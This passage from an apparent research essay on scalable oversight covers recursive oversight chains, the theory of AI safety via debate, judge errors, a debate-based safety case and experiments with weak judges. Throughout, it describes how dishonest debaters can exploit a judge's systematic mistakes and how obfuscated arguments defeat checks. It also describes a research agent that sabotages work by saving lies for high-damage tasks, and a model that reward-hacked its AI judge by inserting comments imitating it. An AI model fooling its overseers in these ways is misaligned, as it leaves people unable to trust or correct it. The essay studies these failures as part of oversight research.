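The result depends on two gaps. The general gap, Δ_g, is the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the final system. The domain gap, Δ_d, is the final system's rating as an opponent in the game minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. If both lines have a slope of 1 and the n stages are equally spaced, the overseer has the same chance at every stage, and the formula becomes

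P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ_d − Δ_g + Δ_g/n)/400)]^(−n).

Suppose the general gap is 800 points and the domain gap is 200. An opponent's capability in the game drops by one point for each point its general capability drops, so an opponent with the same general capability as the first overseer would be 600 points behind that overseer in the game. This advantage makes it possible to oversee a stronger system, and a larger step in general capability reduces this advantage more.

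With a single stage, the overseer faces the final system directly, is 200 points behind, and wins 24 percent of the time. With two stages of 400 general points each, the overseer is 200 points ahead at both stages and wins each 76 percent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 58 percent of the time. With four stages of 200 general points each, the overseer is 400 points ahead at every stage and wins each 91 percent of the time, so the chain succeeds 68 percent of the time.

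In this example, four stages work best, and adding more lowers the chance of success. Even against an opponent of equal general capability, an overseer with a 600-point advantage loses 3 percent of the time. These losses compound, and a chain of twenty stages would succeed only 46 percent of the time. If the opponent has the advantage at equal general capability, Engels and colleagues find that a single stage is best, because no step is small enough to put the overseer ahead.

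The paper spaces the stages equally, but one can extend its formula to chains with missing intermediate systems. Removing two of the intermediate systems from the four-stage chain leaves one step of 200 points and one of 600. The overseer has a 91 percent chance of winning the first stage. In the second, the 600-point gap cancels its head start and leaves it with a 50 percent chance, so the whole chain succeeds about 45 percent of the time. Splitting the 200-point step into smaller ones can't raise this above 50 percent, because the overseer must still win the 600-point stage.

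In the formula, a developer can place intermediate systems wherever they help most, but a real developer can use only the systems that training produces. A jump in capability would damage recursive oversight by leaving a gap between those systems. Saved checkpoints could fill the gap only if they make good overseers.

A chain that works 68 percent of the time would still fall far below the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention a US standard for nuclear reactors, under which core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For a four-stage chain to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, each stage could fail only about once in 40,000. The overseer would then need to be about 1,840 points ahead at every stage, compared with 400 in the example above.

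The risk also accumulates if developers have to repeat the whole process for new systems. If they make an attempt every τ years and each fails with probability f, the chance that they are still in control after t years is (1 − f)^(t/τ). With one attempt a year and a 10 percent risk each time, that chance falls below one half in the seventh year.

### One scale for every ability

The calculation uses a single general rating to predict how well each model will oversee, and later experiments with games suggest that this can be badly wrong. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) had ten models play 14,000 games of a simplified, four-player Mafia. They scored the models separately on deceiving others, revealing what they knew and detecting deception, and found no consistent advantage for larger models. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best at detection, with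 85.7 percent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, then a leading model, was 50.6 percent accurate, about as good as voting at random, so a developer who chose between the two by general capability would have picked the worse overseer.

Rankings also change from one kind of game to another. In *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games for testing language models, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came second among ten models on one group of games, while the 12-billion-parameter version came last.

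A model that is weak in general but unusually good at catching deception could oversee a much stronger one. But developers would have to test models as overseers to find such a model, because they could not identify it from its general rating.

A single rating can mislead even within one game. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo scores can rank players in the wrong order even when a clear order exists. Suppose Ann beats both Bob and Carol 51 percent of the time, and Bob beats Carol 99 percent of the time. Bob wins more games in total, so he gets a higher score than Ann, although she beats him more often than not. Similarly, an overseer could earn a high rating by nearly always catching weak systems and still tend to lose to the system it has to oversee.

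### Stages that depend on each other

Multiplying the stages' chances of success treats the stages as independent. If two independent stages each succeed 76 percent of the time, both succeed 58 percent of the time. If they always fail together, both succeed 76 percent of the time, and if they never fail together, 52 percent. Failures that coincide therefore make the whole chain more likely to succeed, as long as each stage's chance of success stays the same.

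The win rate may not stay the same from stage to stage, however. Engels and colleagues measured single stages between ready-made models, but in a real chain each overseer after the first would be trained under the one before it. If that training left the second overseer with a blind spot that cut its win rate from 76 to 60 percent, a two-stage chain's chance of success would drop from 58 to 46 percent. The researchers acknowledge that dependence between stages could either compound errors or reduce them. Later studies have tested parts of their framework, but apparently nobody has yet run a full chain.

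Blind spots are especially likely to pass between similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family correct 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the small model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51 percent. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. The problem is worse in an oversight chain because neighbors would often be successive versions of one company's model.

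A developer might add a second overseer at each stage as a backup, but shared mistakes would weaken this protection too. Suppose two overseers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that both accept the same false claim:

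p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one overseer misses 10 percent of false claims and the other misses 5 percent, 0.5 percent of false claims get past both when their errors are independent. If the weaker overseer also misses everything the better one misses, 5 percent get past both, and the weaker overseer adds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of different models. If the overseers' errors were correlated that strongly, 2.1 percent of false claims would get past both, about four times as many as with independent errors.

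Choosing overseers from different model families may not solve this. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims by reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from one family, but both models in a pair accepted the same false claims almost as often. This is because how often each overseer is wrong matters as much as how correlated their errors are.

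### The flat part of the curve

Engels and colleagues leave the flat parts of the curve out of their calculation. They argue that an overseer below the threshold g₁, where the slope begins, plays exactly as well as one at the threshold. Its chance against any given opponent is therefore the same, and they can treat it as if it were at g₁. This is correct, but it helps only if a later overseer in the chain gets past the threshold.

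Suppose that, in the example with a general gap of 800, the later overseers are more capable in general but no better at this game, so they all have the same game rating as the first. The opponents are unchanged. A single stage still succeeds 24 percent of the time, but two stages now succeed 18 percent of the time and four stages only 8 percent, because each extra stage just adds another chance to fail.

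A difference in kind would look like this, because no help would make the overseer any better at judging the system. On the slope, every gain in general capability improves the overseer's judgment, so enough gains will close any gap. A calculation that uses only the slope therefore assumes that the gap is one of degree. It gives the number of stages an overseer needs if help works, without testing whether it does.

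A flat stretch in the data would not prove a difference in kind. Engels and colleagues compared different models and did not give the same overseer more time, better explanations or a trusted assistant, any of which might move it onto the sloped part of the curve. The upper flat part can protect the overseer. If a game limits how well an opponent can play, and the overseer can beat an opponent at that limit, further capability doesn't help the opponent, as with checking proofs in Lean.

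The threshold also depends on the size of the task. In Jones's experiments with Hex, the minimum computing power a network needed to outperform random play quadrupled each time the board grew by one row and column, so going from a 3×3 board to a 9×9 board raised it about 4,000-fold. If code review works similarly, a person who can usefully check a short program may be no better than chance on a large one. All the overseers in the four games studied by Engels and colleagues were language models, so the results don't show where a person would fall on the curve.

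## What the theory of debate assumes

In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, the judge in a debate did little better than chance. But the case for debate rests mainly on a theorem from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. The theorem holds even when the debaters are far stronger than the judge, and it requires no chain of intermediate systems between them.

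*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins and the other loses. Developers train the debaters by having them play each other many times. After training, a debater can answer questions without a debate.

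Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, he wins. The judge can decide on this one line of argument, without hearing about beaches or hotel prices, because each debater has chosen the strongest point available. If Alice's best objection to Bali fails, her weaker ones would have failed too.

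The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question for any particular setting, but they proved that the debater arguing for the true answer wins in an idealized version of the game.

### From P to PSPACE

The proof replaces the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n. For a question 100 symbols long, n³ is a million steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly, while 2ⁿ steps would take about 40,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps per second.

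The questions that H can answer alone form the class P. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that H can check, such as whether a network has a round trip that visits each point exactly once. The answer to question q is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some proof x makes H accept. A single AI system could handle these questions by finding x and showing it to H.

Adding a second system lets the judge decide harder questions. If Alice makes a statement x and Bob gives a reply y, Alice can win whenever ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is a statement for which H favors her whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount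 of memory, however long it runs. One such problem is which player wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. A novice could not work this out, but she could watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof uses the older result that any such problem can be rewritten as an alternating chain of "there is" and "for every" that ends in a check the judge can do. The debater who is right then has a winning move at every turn.

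The proof doesn't limit the debaters' computing power, so they can be exponentially faster than the judge. Iterated amplification also corresponds to PSPACE, because recursion with polynomial depth solves exactly the problems in that class. In its basic form, though, amplification needs a person to think of useful subquestions. In debate the debaters choose what to discuss, so debate could work even if no human could find the right subquestion. Irving and colleagues present all this as an analogy, and they don't expect any trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE.

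### One check among a million

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes from 1 to 1,048,576. The right answer is 82,025, but suppose Alice says 82,026. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, and since hers have to add up to 82,026, at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After twenty rounds only one number is left. If it is 91, for example, Alice has to claim that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 7 times 13.

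The possible debates form a tree with two branches at each of 20 levels, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 endpoints. The judge does 20 additions and checks one endpoint. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 1,000 rounds, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. The judge could never do that count, but she knows what a prime is and could count them herself with unlimited time, so by the definition used here she differs from the debaters only in degree.

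In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one step that doesn't follow. If the computation is a network of s simple logic gates, Bob needs log₂ s bits to name a gate. The judge reads those bits plus the gate's two inputs and its output, which makes log₂ s + 3 bits in total. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion.

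The judge can't do much better than this. With k yes-or-no queries, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, there are fewer than 2ᵏ different bits she could read, so an answer that depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires about 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the functions debate can settle with a number of queries proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly extended version of PSPACE. Like the original theorem, theirs assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. They leave open whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether real debates between language models show the same pattern.

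The judge also needs access to facts that neither debater can fake. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In the prime number example, the final check is arithmetic, which the judge can do herself. In a debate about a company's accounts, it might be a bank record, and the result is only as trustworthy as that record.

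### What replaces a small gap

The theorem assumes debaters of roughly equal strength. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues propose using two copies of one model, and perhaps letting each copy see the other's internal calculations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. Two copies are evenly matched however far they exceed the judge, so the assumption holds even if they differ from the judge in kind. It would fail if the debaters differed in kind from each other, which could happen if a developer distrusted a new model and made an older, weaker one argue against it.

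The argument must also break down into steps that the judge can check, and debate can fail here if the debaters differ from the judge in kind. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and must settle a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow the dispute down to one inference. They agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. The judge doesn't know what these terms mean, but she can see that the free functor's uniqueness follows from what the debaters agree on, so she rules against Alice.

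The judge in this example overcomes a gap in concepts because mathematicians have already formalized them, but much reasoning depends on concepts that nobody has formalized. Irving and colleagues mention a judge who has to weigh several pieces of evidence but doesn't understand how to combine probabilities. A debater would have to convince her that a method for combining them is sound before relying on it, and Irving and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for some methods. The gap is still one of degree if a course in statistics would be enough, but if no amount of teaching would help her, the debate ends at a step she can't judge.

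The theorem assumes a judge, H, who can already evaluate every endpoint. Under that assumption, it shows that she can reach the truth even when the computation is long. It can't show that every truth reduces to something she understands, so it doesn't help when a system uses concepts she lacks. A theorem about algorithms can't establish whether people can extend their concepts to cover superhuman ones.

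Finally, the theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. Many people think 91 is prime because its factors are not obvious. Suppose the judge is one of them, and that this time Alice gives the correct total of 82,025. Bob can falsely challenge her count in whichever half contains 91, and keep doing so until only 91 is left. Alice says it isn't prime, the judge disagrees, and Bob wins, even though the judge is wrong about only one endpoint in a million. If her mistakes were random, Bob could not steer the debate toward one, and he would win only about one debate in a million.

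This assumption can fail even when the debaters differ from the judge only in degree, since she could correct her mistake by dividing 91 by 7. As the capability gap grows, the debaters will probably get better at predicting her mistakes. If the gap becomes one of kind, she may make mistakes that she could not find however much she checked.

### Obfuscated arguments

The theorem assumes that whichever debater is right can always find the flaw in the other's argument. Real debaters have limited computing power and may fail to find it. Suppose Alice defends a bridge design with an analysis of about a million steps, arranged in the same 20-level tree. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob has learned from thousands of other designs that a bridge like this will probably collapse, but at each level he can only guess which half of the analysis contains the mistake. His chance of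 reaching it is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If he misses it, the judge checks a sound step and Alice wins with a false conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a debater who defends the wrong answer with a long, complicated chain of argument, to which the opponent has no simple, concise rebuttal.

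The judge can't solve this by taking Bob's word that the analysis has a flaw somewhere. Bob could make the same complaint about a correct analysis, and Alice would have no short way to prove him wrong. The judge must therefore either trust long arguments, including false ones whose flaws nobody can find, or distrust them and reject true ones.

Matching the debaters' abilities doesn't help either, because neither debater can find the mistake. The problem arises when the debaters know too little to expose it, which can happen whether they are slightly or far more capable than the judge.

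### Protocols for limited debaters

In the original protocol, the honest debater may need to know the result of a computation with exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) says that formal work of this type represents the task as a computation that occasionally uses a person's judgment. The protocol then needs only a few of those judgments to catch a false claim. If the bridge analysis has this form, Bob can rerun all million steps, which is easy for a computer, and identify without guessing the first one where his result differs from Alice's. But this requires a step-by-step method that Bob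 is able to run. He has nothing to rerun if his knowledge that the bridge will collapse comes only from long experience with other bridges.

The 2023 protocols also apply to computations that involve chance, which the original protocol for checking long simulations didn't handle. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest debater could choose the random events in a simulation so that each looked plausible but the overall result was extremely unlikely. For example, Alice could report that a fair coin landed heads twenty times in a row. The chance of this is about one in a million, but Bob can't point to any single flip as wrong.

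*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the case in which the honest debater can't find the flaw. One debater, Alice the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

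Bob no longer has to locate the mistake. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires 1,000 steps to be correct, and Bob suspects that about one is wrong. He can give each step a 99.9 percent probability of being correct. Alice can't gain by challenging him, because she doesn't know which step is wrong either. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so Bob's small doubts add up to serious doubt about the conclusion.

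This protection also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, since Bob can spread the same small doubts over a correct argument. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold is unstable, while an argument with several separate lines of support is more stable. The protocol therefore fails to establish some true claims so that it can reject obfuscated false ones.

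The blog post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, by an author who does not work on debate protocols, examines one way to make an argument stable, in which Alice supports each smaller claim with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. With five independent pieces that each point the right way 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 99.1 percent of the time, but if all five are readings from one faulty gauge, the majority is right no more often than the gauge. As the post notes, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't verify independence and list this as an open problem.

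Both new protocols reduce the computation the honest debater needs, but they still rely on a human to judge the claim on which a debate ends, so they don't help a judge who can't understand that claim.

### Judges who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate define the correct answer by the human judge's own judgments. By that definition, a judge who thinks 91 is prime can't be wrong, and the guarantee that the truth wins means only that her opinion wins. To relate that guarantee to the facts, researchers need a theory of how judges err.

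Irving and colleagues were most concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They argued that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate in practice, but they didn't know whether people are above it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which most judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias. AI judges can be misled too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that models trained against an AI judge learn to fool it. They found that adding a debate opponent reduces this, but they don't claim that it eliminates the problem.

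One proposal would require arguments to survive some wrong answers from the judge. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may change the judge's answers however he likes on up to that fraction of questions. If the debaters' abilities are unlimited, Alice can win only if her argument holds up whichever answers he changes.

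This rule protects the judge against false claims by Alice. If Alice says 82,026 because she counts 91 as prime, Bob can lead the debate to 91 and replace the judge's mistaken answer. But Alice can't replace answers, so the rule doesn't stop Bob's trick of falsely challenging a correct total. It also makes some true claims impossible to defend. The total of 82,025 depends on every number in the range, so if Bob may change even one answer in 1,048,576, he can make the total come out wrong. A commenter on the post saw a similar difficulty in debating whether a particular computer program ever stops. The judge's answers that bear on this program may be a tiny fraction of all her possible answers, and Bob could use all his replacements on them.

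The fraction ε also depends on which questions one counts. A judge may be wrong on one in a thousand of the questions people normally ask her. But trained debaters may lead her to strange, rare questions, and she may be wrong on most of those. The post suggests measuring errors on the questions that debates reach. Developers can observe those questions by running the debaters, but they would still have to assume the judge's error rate on them.

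Another commenter asked how anyone could check that rate without knowing the right answers. The reply suggested comparing the judge with a team with more expertise and time. This works if the gap is one of degree, because the team will catch some of her mistakes. If nobody can judge the question, however long they take, the team may make the same mistakes, so its agreement with her wouldn't be evidence that she is right. The reply also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. That shows how much protection developers can get while keeping the system useful, which may be less than they need.

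Zhang and colleagues account for human mistakes in their proof, although their method has a single AI system answering to a human checker. They require known limits on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person makes a mistake in checking. For example, suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and an organizer checks requirements picked at random. If one of 20 requirements fails, each check has a 5 percent chance of finding it, so she needs 90 checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule to below 1 percent. But if she also wrongly rejects a valid requirement in 1 percent of checks, a perfect schedule would pass all 90 only about 40 percent of the time.

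A random check would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding the single flaw in Alice's bridge analysis. Debate is more efficient because an opponent chooses what to check, but a dishonest opponent can use that choice to find the judge's weak points.

A jury might be harder to exploit than a single judge. If judges each make mistakes 20 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of three is wrong 10 percent of the time and a majority of seven only 3 percent. But if all seven believe that 91 is prime, they are as easy to fool as one. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic mistakes by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They report that the paper proposes diverse juries, which may reduce the risk, although adding more judges doesn't help if they share a bias. Voudouris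 and colleagues also consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims an adversary could steer a debate toward, because good average performance gives little protection against an opponent who can choose the question.

Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of a single AI model and gave most of the copies the same false belief. Larger panels did no better than smaller ones. Human juries may be more diverse, but people also share misconceptions, and a debater needs only one that most of the jury holds.

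### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate to be honest and would keep training it while it works. The sketch depends on four claims that researchers can establish only by solving open problems.

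The company must show that the agent has become good at debate, because the theorems assume optimal play and training might not reach it. Irving and colleagues described how training could go in circles. Both debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The agent might also never try the strategies that would beat it, so the sketch requires some guarantee that training explores them.

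The company must also show that an agent that is good at debate is mostly honest. The theorems would support this claim, but obfuscated arguments and mistaken judges could undermine them. In its post, the UK AI Security Institute names systematic human error as a weak point of the safety case.

The remaining claims are that the agent won't become much less honest while it is working, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. A mostly honest agent may be good enough for research that other people will repeat before relying on it. But an agent that is honest 99 percent of the time would give about 100 dishonest answers in 10,000 tasks, and it could save them for the tasks where they do the most damage.

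A difference in kind between the judge and the debaters mainly threatens the claim that skill at debate implies honesty. If the debaters can steer toward questions that no human can judge, even with help, an agent can become excellent at debate by learning which false answers people accept.

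## How experiments imitate a weaker overseer

No theorem can show whether real judges pick the right debater, so researchers test this with people and language models. To score a judge, they need questions whose answers they already know, which rules out questions beyond all human understanding. They instead create a smaller gap between the judge and the debaters, and hope it behaves like the one between people and a superhuman system. They may hide information from the judge, use a less capable AI model as the judge, or ask laypeople to judge questions that experts can answer.

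### Hidden information

Many debate experiments use stories that the judge hasn't read. Julian Michael describes the design in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Two debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue for different answers to a question about it, and they can show the judge certified quotations. The judge, who sees only the debate, stands in for a non-expert, and someone who has read the story stands in for an expert. If debate works, the judge should answer about as well as someone who has read the story.

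Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right in 50 percent of cases. Consultancy imitates a bad case of training on human feedback, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

The earliest experiments with these stories used people as debaters and allowed only one or two turns, and debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between people and 74 percent after a consultancy. But debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

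Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got debates between AI models to work. For each turn they had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 arguments and kept the most persuasive one. Judges chose between two answers, with these results:

| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
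| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

Debate gave the AI judges about three fifths of the benefit of having the story, and the human judges nearly all of it. However, the judges could rely on the quotations because a program had checked them against the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. They also acknowledge that the debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text. A person could remove that advantage by reading for half an hour.

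### Less capable judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge that has the same information as the debaters but less ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were another copy of that model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. Three of the nine question sets had a hidden text, and the other six had none and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science.

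When there was a hidden text, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate than alone. Without a hidden text, most of the advantage disappeared. On the written questions, GPT-3.5 still gained from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate alone. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters no more capable than itself. They regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the best guide to oversight, and conclude that debate gave these two judges a small benefit or none.

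Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested consultancy with the adviser defending the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges usually believed the adviser even when it was wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, they caught far more of these mistakes, though they also rejected more correct answers. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for training, because a judge who rewards wrong answers teaches the model to give them.

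Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found larger gains without hidden information, but only for some judges. The researchers gave programming problems and visual logic puzzles to five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged. Each judge's score, out of 100, averaged how well it recognized correct solutions and how well it recognized wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

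Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two critic-judge pairs that did not benefit. Without a critic, one of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16 to 31 percent, because the judge tended to summarize the criticism without testing it.

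The size of the capability gap did not predict whether debate would help the judge. Debate helped a judge that could solve 65 percent of the problems assess a model that could solve 74 percent, and it helped a judge that could solve 12.5 percent of the puzzles assess a model that could solve 62.5 percent. But it did not help a judge that scored 52 percent assess a model that scored 65 percent.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same research, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead say that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of capability. Five pairs of models are too few to tell whether this threshold or the critic's advantage over the judge explains the results. If the critic's advantage does, debate should become more useful for oversight as AI improves, because that advantage should grow. But if the judge has to be above a threshold, the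 threshold could rise with the difficulty of the work, and people might eventually fall below it.

Another experiment suggests that weak judges do better when their advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In one condition the models debated. In another they looked for the exact point on which they disagreed and could change their answers. Weak AI judges were right 20 percent of the time alone, 49 percent after a debate, 57 percent when the two models gave separate advice and 62 percent after the models cooperated.

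One of the two models was always right, so a judge who guessed would score 50 percent. On average, then, these debates gave the judges no usable information about whom to believe. We learn little about the judges from the cooperation result, because the models agreed on an answer in at least 96 percent of cases and the judge almost always accepted it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. Two dishonest advisers could agree on a false answer, and a judge who accepts whatever they agree on would provide no oversight.

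### Laypeople judging and experts grading

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a more realistic test, now known as sandwiching. It requires a task on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, a model might know more medicine than most people but less than doctors. People without medical training use an oversight method to try to get reliable medical answers out of the model, without help from doctors. The doctors grade the answers afterwards. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that the doctors can check whether they succeeded.

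Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version of this kind of experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering difficult test questions did better than either the assistant or people working alone. The researchers, like Kenton and colleagues later, graded answers with a fixed answer key instead of a group of experts. This is cheaper, but it limits the test to questions with short, settled answers, whereas experts could also have graded an essay or a research plan.

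In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a larger experiment with laypeople and analyzed 507 of their judgments. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger planes in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned the flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and decided the idea wasn't viable. Participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again.

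Among the 92 people in the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, another 80 people questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

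The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges' final score was only 57.6 percent. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points in either direction, so it isn't clear that they ended up better than a coin toss. Combining judges seems to help. When Carro and colleagues sorted participants into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

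The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the AI models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so they had less to gain than the human judges.

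If that explanation is right, the human result is closer to the experiments with hidden stories than it first appears. The questions required unfamiliar facts but no long chains of reasoning. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, but many could probably have found the facts they lacked with a search engine. Carro and colleagues drew the true statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them, so the study also lacked the expert graders that sandwiching requires.

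### Training with debate

Most of these experiments only instructed models to debate. But the original proposal was to train models on the judge's decisions, which gives them many chances to discover what fools the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to show that such training could make judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt failed to show a significant gain.

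*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested debate training on hard mathematics problems. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge's opinion of each solution determined the model's reward, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. Without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

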